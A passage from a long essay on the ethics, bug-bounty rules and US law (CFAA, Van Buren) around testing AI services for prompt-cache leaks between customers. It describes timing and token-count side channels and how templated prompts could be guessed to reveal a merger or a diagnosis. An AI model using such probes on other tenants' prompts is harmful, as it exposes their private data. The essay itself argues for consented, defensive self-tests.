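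The consultant also cannot become more certain just by repeating the request, because the first request may have left its own entry in the cache. Such an entry could mislead another person who checks for the same template soon afterwards. They could get a hit that the consultant caused and draw a false conclusion about the target company.

### Consent from the people whose traces are in the cache

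*The Menlo Report* (Dittrich, Kenneally and colleagues, 2012), funded by the US Department of Homeland Security, is the usual starting point for the ethics of computer security research. It adapts the principles of medical research ethics to computing. Its four principles are respect for persons, beneficence (avoiding harm and weighing risks against benefits), justice, and respect for law and public interest. They extend to anyone a study might harm, including people who aren't its subjects. That includes an AI service's other customers, whose prompts a cache test might expose.

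The department has since archived the document without naming a replacement. Sri Ramulu, Gonzalez Rodriguez and colleagues (2025) observe in *Ethics in Computer Security Research* that people in the field still often treat it as the standard reference, although no set of rules is generally accepted. The document is non-binding guidance, but it addresses corporate researchers as well as academics.

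*The Menlo Report* states that informed consent requires people to receive an accurate description of the project, understand it and agree freely. Consent for one purpose doesn't extend to another, and one member of a group can't consent for the rest. A friendly engineer at a partner company therefore can't agree on the company's behalf. If the company agrees to let the tester look for a planted string, the tester still may not look for the company's real prompts. Those prompts may also describe the company's clients or patients, who haven't consented, so the company should send invented text.

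Researchers sometimes work without consent because asking every tenant of a large service would be impossible. In the United States, the federal rules on human research let an ethics board waive consent under four conditions. The research must involve no more than minimal risk, the waiver must not harm the subjects' rights or welfare, the research must be impractical without the waiver, and the researchers must inform the subjects afterwards where appropriate.

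A probe of a stranger's prompt has trouble meeting most of these conditions. The risk depends on what the prompt contains, which the tester may not know beforehand. The stranger has an interest in keeping the prompt private. The tester can't easily inform the stranger afterwards, because a hit doesn't reveal who sent the text. Researchers can also do without the probe if their purpose is to find out whether the cache is shared.

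An ethics board may also fail to see that a study involves people. Sri Ramulu and colleagues describe a well-known case in which researchers tested whether they could slip vulnerabilities into open-source software by trying it on the live Linux project without the developers' consent. Their university's board decided that this was not research on human subjects. The security community disagreed, and the researchers withdrew a paper that a leading conference had already accepted. A board could make the same mistake with a cache probe, because it looks like a measurement of a machine.

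A provider's permission to test its service should not be read as permission to look for particular customers' text. *The Menlo Report* allows that a network or platform owner may sometimes consent on users' behalf when asking them individually is impracticable, but it also tells researchers to consider what those users have actually authorised. Customers who let a provider process their prompts have not obviously agreed to let another customer search for those prompts. A provider that wants to help can supply extra test accounts, so that nobody has to consent for anybody else.

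### Whether a probe is ever necessary

If testers can show that the leak exists using only their own accounts, they need a further justification for probing other people's prompts. Once they have shown that strangers share a cache, finding a stranger's text adds only information about that person.

The 2024 audit suggests that providers don't need to see a real victim either. Gu and colleagues presented evidence from only random strings and their own accounts, and at least five providers changed their systems or documentation in response. OpenRouter has been less forthcoming, but it received enough evidence to reproduce the problem, and a list of its customers' prompts would hardly have made the finding clearer.

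Two test accounts can't show how many customers a leak affects. A probe is easier to justify for that question, but guessing at other people's prompts would be a poor way to answer it, since it would detect only the prompts the tester thought to guess. A provider or gateway can count the affected requests from its own records. The sensible course is to show that the leak exists and ask the company that holds the records to measure its extent.

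In *Ethical Frameworks and Computer Security Trolley Problems*, Kohno, Acar and Loh (2023) show how two established approaches to ethics can reach different conclusions about the same security research. A consequentialist, who judges an action by its results, might accept a probe of one hospital's prompts if it led to better protection for thousands of patients. A deontologist, who judges an action by duties and rights, might reject the probe because it invades the privacy of patients who never agreed to it. But they would disagree only if the probe achieved something a self-test can't. If the probe and the self-test would lead to the same repair, the consequentialist should also prefer the self-test because it does less harm.

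Under *The Menlo Report*, researchers weigh the risk to individuals against the benefit to society, and their own benefit doesn't count. A company checking whether its confidential prompts are safe is mostly acting for itself. That is a good reason to run a self-test, but a weak reason to impose a risk on another company that gains nothing from it.

Motives can also be mixed. HackerOne, which hosts programmes for reporting security flaws, defines good-faith research partly as access *solely* for testing, investigating or correcting a flaw, carried out in a way designed to avoid any harm to individuals or the public. A company that tests a suspected leak with its competitor's template would struggle to meet that standard, even if it also cared about the flaw. HackerOne advises researchers to ask before doing anything borderline.

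### Do random strings misrepresent the real risk?

A reasonable objection to self-tests is that they use prompts of random letters, which businesses don't send in practice. Fahey concedes that such prompts may not reflect typical patterns of cache hits in production. The tests can therefore overestimate or underestimate how often those hits occur.

A test with long strings may exaggerate the exposure of short prompts. Gu and colleagues could distinguish cache hits from misses fairly well when prompts were longer than roughly 1,000 tokens, but their accuracy fell to guessing as prompts became very short. It also fell as the matching part of the prompt shrank. A company whose prompts share only a brief opening may therefore be less exposed than its test results suggest.

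However, real prompts can often be guessed, unlike random strings. Pennas and colleagues used an ordinary language model to fill in hidden details in real prompts that contained secrets, and it succeeded in up to 52.5% of cases. Prompts built on a known template, with blanks for personal information, may be especially easy to guess. A self-test with random letters shows whether a leak exists, but not how easily an outsider could guess the company's prompts.

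A tester can study that second matter without involving another tenant. The company knows its own prompts, so it can judge how much of each one an outsider could predict. It can also run open-source serving software on its own machines and replay realistic prompts there. Sun and colleagues took this approach, replaying 5,713 requests from public chats against a model of a cache to examine how much caching a gateway could safely keep. Researchers commonly avoid live services when they experiment with more dangerous techniques. *HijackKV* (2026) tested a way of corrupting a model's answers through reused cache data without involving private user data, real users or production services. *Shadow in the Cache* (2025) used only public datasets in its experiments.

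Public data also needs care. *When Shuffling Fails* (2026) uses public conversations with anything marked as toxic or redacted removed, but warns that sensitive text may remain. Invented prompts with the same structure avoid this problem.

A replica may behave differently from the commercial service, because the tester doesn't know exactly how the service routes requests or how long it keeps entries. Consenting organisations can learn some of this by exchanging realistic, invented prompts on the live service. Each prompt should start with a fresh random string so that it can't match a stranger's. Some uncertainty will remain about how the service treats ordinary traffic, but examining that traffic would require the consent of the people who sent it.

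### Is one yes-or-no answer too little to matter?

A single hit gives the prober only a yes or no about text it already had. For most prompts, that is probably too little to worry about. It hardly matters, for example, whether someone has asked a model to summarise a public report.

For some prompts, though, a cache hit can expose a secret without revealing any words the prober hadn't already typed. If a law firm's standard merger agreement is widely available, a prober could fill in the names of two listed companies. A hit that extends past the names would suggest that someone is preparing a merger between them, and a trader could profit from that before the public knew. Similarly, if a clinic's referral letters always open with the same form, followed by the patient's name and diagnosis, someone who knows the form and the patient could confirm a guess at the diagnosis.

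A false hit can also do damage. With the figures used earlier, about one hit in 21 would be false, and an employer who believed it might treat a healthy person as ill. Even a correct hit on the merger text doesn't prove that a deal exists, since whoever submitted the text may have been running an exercise or testing a rumour of their own.

A probe can harm someone without causing anything as concrete as a lost job or a bad trade. USENIX, which runs a leading security conference, asked authors for the 2026 meeting to consider violations of rights, such as users' right to privacy, even when no tangible harm follows. By that standard, a prober who learns a patient's diagnosis has wronged the patient even if the prober tells nobody.

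Small answers also add up. Sun and colleagues recovered eight words, choosing each from only four options, and together those words distinguish one message from 65,536 possible ones. A rule that excused any single question as trivial would have no obvious point at which to start forbidding further questions.

### When a self-test exposes someone by accident

A tester can come across another tenant's data by accident, most likely by using a real prompt instead of a random string. If the company built its application on a public template, the test may hit a cached copy that another tenant stored. The tester then learns something about that tenant and may wrongly conclude that the company's own accounts share a cache. A semantic cache, which matches questions by meaning, is riskier because an ordinary question could in principle return an answer written for someone else.

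*A Guide to Stakeholder Analysis for Cybersecurity Researchers* (2025) lists the exposure of sensitive information among the harms that security research can cause, so the tester should plan for it. *The Menlo Report* recommends preparing a list of people to contact and, when researchers can't reach everyone affected, notifying a service provider that can limit the harm. For a cache test, this almost always means notifying the provider or gateway, since the tester won't know whose data they have seen.

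Once something unexpected appears, the tester should stop rather than resend the request to confirm it. Resending it would turn an accident into a deliberate look at another person's data. The time, the request's identifier and the cached-token count are usually enough for the provider to investigate, so the tester seldom needs to keep the text itself. If they must keep some of it, they should restrict access and delete it once it is no longer needed for the investigation. Providers' rules may impose other duties at this point.

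How accidental an exposure is depends on what the tester knew. USENIX expects researchers to take responsibility for harms they discover only afterwards. It also states that it is unethical to foresee a harm, go ahead anyway and then write up how others might avoid it. A company that has already received another customer's answer from a semantic cache can't repeat the test a month later and call the exposure accidental.

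### The load on shared machines

Testing also uses computing power that other customers are sharing. For experiments on live services without informed consent, USENIX told authors to consider the provider's costs, including processor time and staff effort, as well as the effect on ordinary users. It asked them to reduce even small risks by scaling the experiment down or choosing another method, even a more difficult one. That others had already run similar experiments was not a sufficient excuse. (For 2027, USENIX has dropped the compulsory ethics appendix, though it still strongly encourages one.)

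A careful self-test puts little load on a service. Fahey's study took about 9,000 requests. Even the 34 million tokens used in the most expensive 2024 test would be negligible for OpenRouter, which by its own count handles more than 200 trillion a month. That many tokens might matter on a small company's server, because every new random string takes up cache memory and may push out an entry that another customer was about to reuse.

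Where token counts are available, the four-request version puts less load on the service. If timing is the only option, a quiet hour is better because fewer customers are waiting and the timing gap is easier to see.

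## What do providers' rules permit, and whom do they protect?

Microsoft encourages customers to do almost exactly what a self-test of a shared cache requires. Its rules for security testing, which cover its AI services as well as the rest of its cloud, recommend "creating test accounts or trial tenants" to check how well the service keeps accounts and tenants apart. The same rules prohibit attempts to access, scan or test a tenant on Azure, Microsoft's cloud platform, "that you do not own or have explicit permission to test". A customer may therefore open two trial tenants and look from one for traces of the other, but may not look for traces of another customer's tenant without permission.

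Microsoft has not required customers to get its approval before testing Azure resources since June 2017. A consultant who runs the test for a customer still needs that customer's written authorisation, which Microsoft won't give on the customer's behalf.

Microsoft also invites attempts to break out of shared containers, the sealed-off compartments in which several customers' programs run on one machine, as long as the tester stops once an attempt succeeds. Testing shared infrastructure is therefore not banned in itself, but other people's data is off limits, and testers may not extract customer "metadata". The rules don't mention prompt caches, but a cache hit on a rival's template is arguably metadata, since it shows that somebody recently sent that text.

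The same list includes model architectures, so even a careful tester could break the rule unintentionally. Gu and colleagues inferred the design of an OpenAI embedding model from cache hits on their own random strings. It is debatable whether inferring a design from one's own results counts as extracting an architecture, so a tester on Azure who wants to pursue such a finding should ask Microsoft first.

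### How the other providers compare

Other large providers draw the line in much the same place, but the details differ. The table compares the rules of OpenAI's security bug bounty as they stood in July 2024, Anthropic's bug bounty rules of 7 May 2026, Google's *Cloud Security FAQ*, and AWS's *Vulnerability Reporting* policy. (A bug bounty is a programme that pays outsiders for reporting flaws. AWS is Amazon Web Services, which runs Bedrock.)

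| | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google Cloud | AWS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Several accounts | Yes, if the tester owns them | Yes, if the tester opens them with a HackerOne email address | No rule on the number of accounts | Yes, if the tester owns them |
| Tests involving other customers | Only with OpenAI's authorisation | No attacks that compromise the security or confidentiality of their accounts | Tests may affect only the tester's own projects | Only with written permission from AWS or the account's owner |
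| Traffic | No disruption of systems | No denial of service, and no tools that generate substantial traffic | No figure, but other customers must not feel the effect | No flooding |
| Duty on meeting somebody else's data | Stop, report it and delete all copies | Don't use or keep it, and mention it in the report | No specific duty | Stop and report it immediately |
| Timing leaks | No mention | No mention, but infrastructure flaws are in scope | No mention | No mention |
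| Legal protection | Safe harbour for research that follows the rules | No legal action if Anthropic judges that the tester acted in good faith | No promise | No legal action, except over research that targets other customers |

Google's FAQ is the weakest guide to current practice because it has no date and still uses the name G Suite, which Google retired in 2020. It also gives only some of the rules and refers customers to the terms of service and a reward programme for the rest.

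The second row matters to a company that wants to test with a consenting partner. AWS lets a tester use the partner's account with the partner's written permission, but under OpenAI's 2024 rules only OpenAI could authorise that. If the partner sends its own random strings from its own account and the tester never logs in to it, both companies might count as using only their own accounts. Asking OpenAI first would be safer than relying on that reading.

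At AWS, a partner's consent covers only that partner's accounts and resources, so it can't authorise a search through whatever else a shared cache contains. AWS reserves the right to act against research that targets other customers, including unauthorised access to their environments and the "monitoring/collection" of their operations. A self-test targets nobody else, but guessing at a named company's prompt closely fits that description.

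None of these rules, including Microsoft's, sets a maximum number of requests. On its HackerOne page, AWS tells researchers not to attempt tests that involve excessive traffic unless it has explicitly authorised them, but it doesn't define "excessive". The most expensive version of the 2024 timing audit used 6,750 requests. Spread over 24 hours, that is about one request every 13 seconds, which few people would call excessive. Sending them all at once might trigger an automatic block, and the resulting queue would also spoil the timings.

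No provider in the table mentions timing leaks, so a tester can't be sure that a report of one will qualify. It would also be unwise to assume that testing for them is allowed. For example, AWS's *Load and penetration testing* guide for Amazon Connect, its call-centre service, treats the service as closed to customers' security tests and notes that it is missing from AWS's list of permitted services. That list covers tests of a customer's own cloud resources. A provider's cache is part of the provider's service, so the vulnerability-reporting policy is more relevant. Under that policy, AWS strongly encourages researchers to send in their planned method before they start.

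Good test design also helps bring the result within scope. AWS asks reporters to describe a realistic attack and its effect on security, and rejects flaws that people can use only against themselves. A hit within one account would probably not qualify. A hit between two separate organisations is much stronger evidence, because it shows that an outsider could detect a customer's prompts. Even then, a provider may decide that the sharing is intentional and only document it. Anthropic pays $100, at its discretion, for reports that lead it to describe a security risk in its documentation.

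### How much testing counts as proof

Providers also limit what a tester may do after finding a flaw. Microsoft forbids any use of the flaw beyond an initial proof of concept. Anthropic allows only what is "minimally required to reasonably prove" that the flaw exists. AWS allows slightly more, permitting researchers to do what is necessary to demonstrate or clarify the problem.

These limits can conflict with good statistical practice. A tester who set the number of trials beforehand should complete them all, but a provider that expects the tester to stop at the first sign of a leak might see the remaining trials as exploitation.

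The conflict is smaller than it looks if timing is the only signal, because one fast reply can't prove a leak and the whole planned run of a few hundred pairs is the proof of concept. If the provider reports token counts, a clear hit between accounts on a fresh random string is strong evidence, and a few planned repeats are enough to rule out a faulty reading. Five trials of the four-request test take only 20 requests. A tester should get the provider's agreement before running hundreds more to estimate how often the leak occurs, since that goes beyond proving that it exists.

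### When the contract and the research policy disagree

The customer's contract with the provider may contain restrictions that the research policy doesn't mention. Two that are especially relevant to a cache test are a ban on reverse engineering (figuring out how a product works by examining it) and a limit on extra accounts, which providers may impose to stop customers from evading usage limits or claiming free credit twice.

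Whether a self-test counts as reverse engineering depends on the wording of the provider's ban. A ban on recovering source code hardly applies to a test that sends ordinary requests and records the replies, but a ban on discovering how the service works might, since the test reveals the cache's scope. The customer has a good defense if the evidence is a token count, because the provider reports that figure to every customer. Timing evidence is more open to dispute, because the customer uses it to infer something the provider didn't choose to reveal.

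Providers differ on what happens when their testing rules conflict with their other terms. AWS's vulnerability-reporting policy prevails over any inconsistent terms, and OpenAI's 2024 bounty rules contained a similar clause. Microsoft's purchase terms apply alongside its testing rules, and a customer that breaches either can lose its account. Google likewise requires testers to follow its terms of service and acceptable use policy. Anthropic's bounty rules contain no clause on conflicts with other agreements. Anthropic promises not to take legal action over research it accepts as good faith, but that promise doesn't rule out closing an account.

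Even a clause that gives the research policy priority over other terms may not settle whether a tester can open a second account. If a contract forbids extra accounts but the policy requires testers to use only accounts they own, a tester might argue that the policy allows a second account. The provider could reply that the rules don't conflict, because testers can obey both by using accounts they already have. AWS and OpenAI also require researchers to follow their other relevant agreements, which strengthens the provider's reply.

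Getting the provider's written confirmation avoids a dispute over whether its rules permit the test. Sun and colleagues report that OpenAI customers have to ask the company for a second organisation, so they can explain the purpose in the same message. Customers should also save a dated copy of the rules, because providers can change them. When Anthropic updates its policy, the old version continues to apply to flaws that researchers have already disclosed. It is less clear which version applies to a test run before the change but reported after it.

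### Security programmes and safety programmes

AI companies often handle security flaws separately from problems with what their models say or do. On 25 March 2026, OpenAI launched a Safety Bug Bounty for misuse and safety risks that don't qualify as security vulnerabilities (OpenAI, 2026). The program covers, for example, an instruction hidden in somebody else's text that makes a user's AI agent leak the user's private information.

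A cache leak between customers belongs in OpenAI's older security programme, which covers flaws that give users access to features, data or functions beyond their permissions. The safety programme might suit a side finding, such as the design of the embedding model, because it accepts reports of flaws that expose OpenAI's proprietary information. The teams behind the two programmes can pass reports to each other, so a report sent to the wrong one may still reach the right team.

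Both programmes protect other customers by limiting researchers to their own accounts. According to ITPro's *OpenAI is cracking down on AI misuse with a new bug bounty*, any account used as the victim in a safety test must be a test account that the researcher owns. SecurityWeek's *OpenAI Launches Bug Bounty Program for Abuse and Safety Risks* reports that the safety programme follows the security programme's rules, with several additions. This suggests that the own-accounts rule from 2024 was still in force in 2026.

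How a tester describes a finding may affect where it goes. OpenAI's 2024 security rules excluded issues with the content of prompts and responses unless they had a further, verifiable effect on security. Anthropic's bounty also excludes model content and gives a separate email address for jailbreaks (prompts that get a model to ignore its safety rules). A hurried reader could mistake a report about "detecting prompts" for a complaint about the model. Writing "one account can detect another account's requests" makes it clearer that the separation between customers has failed.

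### The proposal for an AI safe harbour

The division between security and safety has left some researchers with less protection than others. In *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (red teaming means testing a system by imitating an adversary), Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues (2024) argued that existing safe harbours covered research into traditional security flaws but not most research into harmful or unwanted model behaviour. They proposed two voluntary commitments for AI companies.

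Under the legal safe harbour, a company would not sue or threaten good-faith researchers who follow its disclosure policy. It would treat their research as authorised and waive any contract terms that forbid it, but only for that research. If someone else sued, the company would make it known that the researchers had acted in good faith.

The technical safe harbour would protect researchers' access to the service. A company would make reasonable efforts not to penalise researchers' accounts, offer a transparent way to appeal suspensions, and restore accounts it had wrongly penalised. It would also run an access programme in which research proposals are reviewed independently and promptly. Longpre and colleagues suggested that universities or non-profit organisations could approve researchers, which would stop companies from admitting only people they like.

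A corporate spy could claim to be a researcher. Longpre and colleagues reply that protection would depend on what the person did, judged afterwards, and that anyone who had violated privacy would lose it. This works fairly well for cache tests. Someone who tested only their own accounts can produce the random strings, the records of both accounts and a plan written beforehand, evidence that someone who searched for a rival's template can't match. But a later judgement doesn't undo the exposure, so providers still have good reason to block suspicious requests as they arrive.

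Longpre and colleagues criticised Anthropic and Meta for reserving "sole discretion" to decide whether a researcher had acted in good faith. Anthropic still reserves it under its rules of May 2026, but generally presumes good faith in researchers who meet its listed conditions. One is that they test solely to find a potential vulnerability and report it to Anthropic. A company that is testing only to decide whether to keep buying the service might not meet that condition. A customer that wants this presumption of good faith should plan from the start to report whatever it finds.

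### What companies have adopted since

In response to an early draft of the proposal, OpenAI extended its safe harbour to cover research on model vulnerabilities and academic research on model safety, though Longpre and colleagues found the scope of the change somewhat ambiguous.

On 20 January 2026, HackerOne (2026) launched its Good Faith AI Research Safe Harbor, a standard form of the legal commitment. Companies that adopt it agree to treat good-faith AI research as authorised and not to take legal action over it. They also grant limited exemptions from restrictive terms of service and support researchers if third parties bring claims over authorised research.

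For a cache test, HackerOne's Gold Standard Safe Harbor, introduced in 2022, is probably more useful than the newer AI version. HackerOne says the older version covers web applications, APIs, infrastructure and software, and a shared cache is infrastructure even though an AI model uses it. The AI version covers behaviour peculiar to AI systems, such as unintended outputs and ways around safety measures. A company can adopt both, which would remove any doubt about whether the cache is covered as infrastructure or as AI, but adopting either doesn't add systems to the company's list of permitted targets.

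HackerOne also differs from Anthropic on who should decide what counts as good faith. It argues that a company shouldn't decide alone, and that the two sides should turn to common best practice if they can't agree. It also argues that a company shouldn't withdraw protection retroactively.

Not all providers have adopted these safe harbours. New HackerOne programmes get the Gold Standard by default, but a company has to switch on the AI version. Anthropic had the Gold Standard on an earlier disclosure programme, which it closed to new reports in May 2026. HackerOne's record of the bounty that replaced it, dated the same day, leaves the fields for both safe harbours blank, which may mean that Anthropic hadn't adopted them or that nobody had filled in the fields. AWS's record from July 2025 marks the Gold Standard as not adopted, though AWS makes some similar promises in its own words. HackerOne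 displays a badge on the page of each programme that has adopted a safe harbour, so a tester can check just before starting.

Progress on protecting researchers from account bans has been less visible. The commitments HackerOne announced at the launch did not include such protection. Stanford HAI's *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research* (2025) reports that none of seven major developers offered comprehensive protection for outside research. But that finding comes from the 2024 review by Longpre and colleagues, so it isn't separate evidence that nothing had changed by 2025.

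### Account bans and the reasons for limits

Longpre and colleagues report that OpenAI, Anthropic, Inflection and Midjourney had each suspended accounts during public-interest research, but they withhold most of the details to protect the researchers, which makes the cases hard to assess. In the one case they describe, the image-generation company Midjourney repeatedly suspended an artist who was investigating whether its system copied existing images. The artist received no warning or explanation and soon lost hundreds of dollars in subscriptions.

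These reports show that suspensions happen, but not how often. Longpre et al. relied partly on informal discussions with colleagues who had chosen to do such research, and they acknowledge that this leaves out people deterred by the risk. Much of the research also tried to make models produce forbidden content, which providers' filters are designed to catch. A cache test sends random letters, which contain nothing forbidden, so it may attract less attention, although its repetitive requests could still look like an attack.

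Providers' limits are understandable because they can't see the motives behind the requests they receive, and a delay in stopping a real attack could harm other customers. Microsoft therefore reserves the right to interrupt any attack in progress, even if it turns out to be part of a valid test. AWS bars tests of Amazon Connect because of the "inherent risk of damage". OpenAI said its 2024 rules were meant to help distinguish good-faith hacking from malicious attacks.

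These reasons justify capping traffic and requiring testers to stop when they encounter someone else's data. They less convincingly justify suspending accounts without explanation or appeal, since a provider can block an account first and hear from its owner afterwards. Google invites customers to appeal if it flags their intentional activity as suspicious, and promises to respond within two business days. Microsoft asks testers who receive an abuse notice to reply with their authorisation and a description of the test.

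Anthropic tries to prevent such mistakes by making researchers identify themselves. They must open accounts with a HackerOne email address and attach their HackerOne name to every request, which lets Anthropic recognise a test while it is running. A company that tests quietly from its ordinary accounts therefore isn't following the bounty rules and shouldn't count on their protection.

A suspension can harm a business more than a researcher. If a company runs its customer-service chatbot on the account it uses for testing, a false alarm could take the chatbot offline. Separate test accounts reduce that risk, though the provider might link them to the company and suspend all its accounts. A suspended tester should appeal rather than open a new account. OpenAI's safety programme treats ways of evading suspensions as flaws worth reporting, so a tester who evades one would look like the abusers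 that suspensions are meant to stop.

### What a provider cannot waive

A safe harbour binds only the company that offers it. A provider can promise not to sue a tester, but it cannot waive anyone else's claims.

Suppose a consultant uses a leaked template to test whether a games studio is sending that template through a shared cache. Even if the provider decided that the consultant had acted in good faith, the studio could still bring any claims the law allows. AWS says its safe harbour doesn't bind third parties. If a third party sues a researcher, AWS promises to make it known that the researcher acted in good faith, which might help in court but wouldn't stop the case.

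GitHub, a code-hosting company owned by Microsoft, has a partial remedy. It shares the substance of a researcher's report with an affected third party only after that party promises not to take legal action. This can work if the third party is, for example, a software supplier that needs to fix the flaw. It is much less practical for a shared cache, where a hit doesn't identify the sender and thousands of customers may be affected.

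Providers can't rule out a prosecution either. Longpre and colleagues acknowledge that their proposed legal safe harbour would protect researchers from civil but not criminal liability. AWS promises not to report good-faith researchers, which makes a prosecution less likely, but prosecutors can learn of a case from someone else. The US Justice Department has a policy against prosecuting good-faith security research, but HackerOne's chief legal and policy officer, Ilona Cohen, says it "doesn't necessarily apply to all AI research" (Johnson, 2026, *HackerOne rolls out industry framework to support 'good faith' AI research*).

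Anthropic's promise is also subject to the company's own legal obligations. If a court ordered Anthropic to hand over records of a test, it would presumably comply.

These gaps matter much more for a probe than for a self-test. A self-test with random strings involves no other customer's text, so other customers have little to complain about. The provider is the company most likely to object, and it can waive its own objections. Someone who runs a probe most needs protection from the company whose prompts they looked for, which the provider can't give.

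### Permission across a gateway

A test through a gateway needs permission from two companies, because it uses the customer's account at the gateway and the gateway's account at the provider.

Suppose a law firm opens two accounts at OpenRouter and sends random strings from both to an OpenAI model. The firm owns both of those accounts, but all the requests reach OpenAI through an account that belongs to OpenRouter. This is still a self-test because the firm wrote every prompt, but it doesn't clearly satisfy a rule that testers may interact only with their own accounts. Under AWS's rules, OpenRouter could solve this problem by giving written permission as the account's owner, but OpenAI's 2024 rules would require permission from OpenAI.

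The provider's permission doesn't extend to the gateway's systems. In its *Responsible Disclosure Policy*, Anthropic excludes systems that third parties own or operate and tells researchers to follow those parties' own policies. AWS likewise can't authorise research on third-party infrastructure. HackerOne's AI safe harbour covers only systems that the adopting company owns or controls. If a gateway adopted it, the promise would cover the gateway's routing software but not the provider's cache, and the leak that Fahey found depends on both.

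The gateway may also be responsible for what its users do. A March 2022 version of AWS's *Penetration Testing* policy made resellers responsible for their customers' security testing. A gateway under a similar term could receive a complaint about a test it didn't know about. If the provider then suspended the gateway's credentials, every customer who depended on them could lose service. This is a strong reason to warn the gateway before testing, even if its rules don't require it.

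A tester should therefore write to both the gateway and the provider before starting. The message should name the accounts, explain that every prompt will be random text the tester wrote, and give the dates and the maximum number of requests. The tester should also ask the gateway to confirm that its contract with the provider allows the test, because only those two companies are likely to have seen it.

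If the provider doesn't reply, the tester can reduce the problem by using its own provider credentials through the gateway, so that the account at the provider is its own. This can show whether the tester's prompts stay separate under that arrangement, but not whether they would under the shared credentials that most of the gateway's users rely on. The tester could instead install an open-source gateway and connect it to its own provider account. It would then control everything except the provider's service, but would learn only how the software behaves, not how a commercial operator has configured it.

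The gateway is better placed than its customers to test the shared arrangement. It can create two user accounts, send random strings from both through its own credentials and read the token counts. Because the gateway owns every account in the test, this fits the provider's rule about testing only your own accounts much better. A customer that can't get permission to run its own test can ask the gateway to run this one and share the full results, including the controls and any failed trials.

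## When could a test break United States law?

The main US criminal law against hacking, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act of 1986 (CFAA), depends on authorisation, which means permission from whoever is entitled to control access to a computer or its data. A paying customer has permission to use the service, so it is very unlikely to break this law by looking for its own random strings. The law is less clear for a customer that looks for a rival's prompt. Courts have not settled what kinds of rule can limit authorisation, and no court appears to have decided whether working out a fact from a response time counts as obtaining information.

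### What the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act prohibits

The offence most relevant to a cache test, in subsection (a)(2), is intentionally accessing a computer without authorisation, or exceeding authorised access, and thereby obtaining information. The U.S. Code's *Title 18—Crimes and Criminal Procedure* covers information from any "protected computer". An inference service's servers clearly qualify, because the term includes any computer used in interstate or foreign commerce, even one abroad if its use affects American commerce.

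A first offence normally carries up to a year in prison. The maximum rises to five years if the offender acted for commercial advantage or private gain, if the information was worth more than $5,000, or if the offence furthered another crime or a tort (a civil wrong such as fraud). A company looking for a competitor's prompt would almost certainly be seeking a commercial advantage, so if the probe is illegal, it could be a felony. The CFAA also punishes attempts, so a prober who gets a miss could still have broken the law.

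Subsection (a)(5) covers damage, which the CFAA defines as impairing the integrity or availability of data or a system. An ordinary self-test causes no such damage, but a tester who deliberately overloaded a small gateway might commit this offence even if every prompt was their own.

### Van Buren and the closed gate

The leading case on exceeding authorised access is the Supreme Court's *Van Buren v. United States* (2021). Nathan Van Buren, a police sergeant in Georgia, used his own valid login to look up a licence plate in a police database for about $5,000, although his department allowed officers to use the database only for police work. A jury convicted him under the CFAA, but the Court reversed the conviction by six votes to three.

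The case depended on the definition of exceeding authorised access, which is to use permitted access to obtain information "that the accesser is not entitled so to obtain". The majority read this as covering information in parts of the computer that are off-limits to the person, such as particular files, folders or databases. Someone who is allowed to open a folder doesn't exceed authorised access by opening it for a bad reason. Justice Barrett called this a "gates-up-or-down inquiry", meaning that a person either can or can't enter a system, or a given area inside it. Van Buren was allowed to access the licence-plate records, so searching them for money wasn't a CFAA offence. Barrett added that, on the government's reading, an employee who read the news on a work computer could be a criminal.

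In a footnote, the court left open whether only technical barriers count as gates or whether limits in contracts and policies count too. The next footnote links authorisation to authentication, the check that a user's credentials are valid, and a commentary in Lawfare notes that this seems to favour the technical view. The difference could be decisive for a cache test. If a provider's servers accept a request but its terms forbid testing the cache, the gate is up on the technical view but may be down if contractual limits count.

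Later appeals courts have mostly leaned towards the technical view. In *hiQ Labs v. LinkedIn*, the Ninth Circuit, which covers California and other western states, held that collecting publicly available data from a website isn't access "without authorization", as Ropes & Gray's *Tool or Intruder* (2026) explains. That ruling is less helpful for testing an inference service, because using one requires an account.

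*NRA Group v. Durenleau* (2025) is closer. A debt-collection firm sued two employees after one of them used the other's password and they shared a spreadsheet of passwords, against company policy. The Third Circuit, which covers Pennsylvania, New Jersey and Delaware, ruled for the employees. According to the law firm Ogletree Deakins, the court held that current employees don't violate the CFAA by breaching workplace computer policies "absent evidence of code-based hacking". The Supreme Court declined to hear the case on 30 March 2026 (Mealey's, 2026, *High Court Denies Debt Firm's Petition In CFAA Suit Against Ex-Workers*), so the ruling stands but isn't binding outside the Third Circuit. The judges' main concern was that private policies would define a federal crime. A provider's terms of service raise the same concern, although the case involved employees rather than customers.

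In *Facebook v. Power Ventures* (2016), the Ninth Circuit held that a company accessed Facebook without authorisation when it kept using the site after receiving a cease-and-desist letter, even though Facebook users had shared their passwords with the company. Jones Day's *Authorized by the User, Blocked by the Platform* (2026) describes the ruling as letting a platform revoke a third party's access. Testers should therefore stop if the provider tells them to in writing, even if the test is harmless.

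### Two requests from the same customer

Suppose a software company uses valid credentials to send two requests from its own paid account, one to find its own random string and the other to find a rival's confidential template.

With the random string, it is hard to find a closed gate, because the company may use the service and learns only about its own stored text. If its contract forbids cache tests, anyone bringing a CFAA claim would have to show that a contract alone can close a gate, which *Van Buren* left open and *Durenleau* rejected for employees. They would also have to identify information that the company wasn't entitled to obtain. The best candidate is the cache's scope, but many providers now publish that.

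The company would weaken its claim to be an authorised customer if it used stolen credentials or opened a new account after the provider had banned it.

The rival's template is a harder case. The company could argue that it never entered the rival's account. It sent text to a service that accepts any text, and the service's own software compared that text with the cache. The company could add that Van Buren also had a bad motive, yet the Supreme Court held that he did not violate the statute. The rival could reply that a service with separate accounts has separate areas, that its prompts belong in its own area, and that a side channel gets information out of that area without going through the access controls.

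Which argument is stronger probably depends on how the provider built the cache. If the provider deliberately shares one cache among all customers, the prober has no internal barrier to get around. If the provider separates organisations and the prober exploits a flaw in that separation, the rival can point to a real barrier. A gateway is an intermediate case, because its users have separate accounts but nobody has built a barrier between their cached prompts. The CFAA may therefore protect customers least on the services that share their prompts most widely.

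### Is a response time information?

The CFAA does not define "obtains" or "information", and both words are broad. When Congress was considering the 1986 act, the Senate Judiciary Committee explained that observing data would count as obtaining it, even without copying or removing it. A prober who confirms that a rival is preparing a merger has learned something valuable, even without seeing a stored document.

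The Supreme Court considered inference in a different context in *Kyllo v. United States* (2001). Police had pointed a heat sensor at a house and inferred from the warmth of a wall and the roof that someone was growing cannabis inside. The court held that this was a search, even though the police had to infer what was in the house. *Kyllo* concerned constitutional limits on the police, so it is only an analogy, but it shows that judges don't necessarily see inference as harmless.

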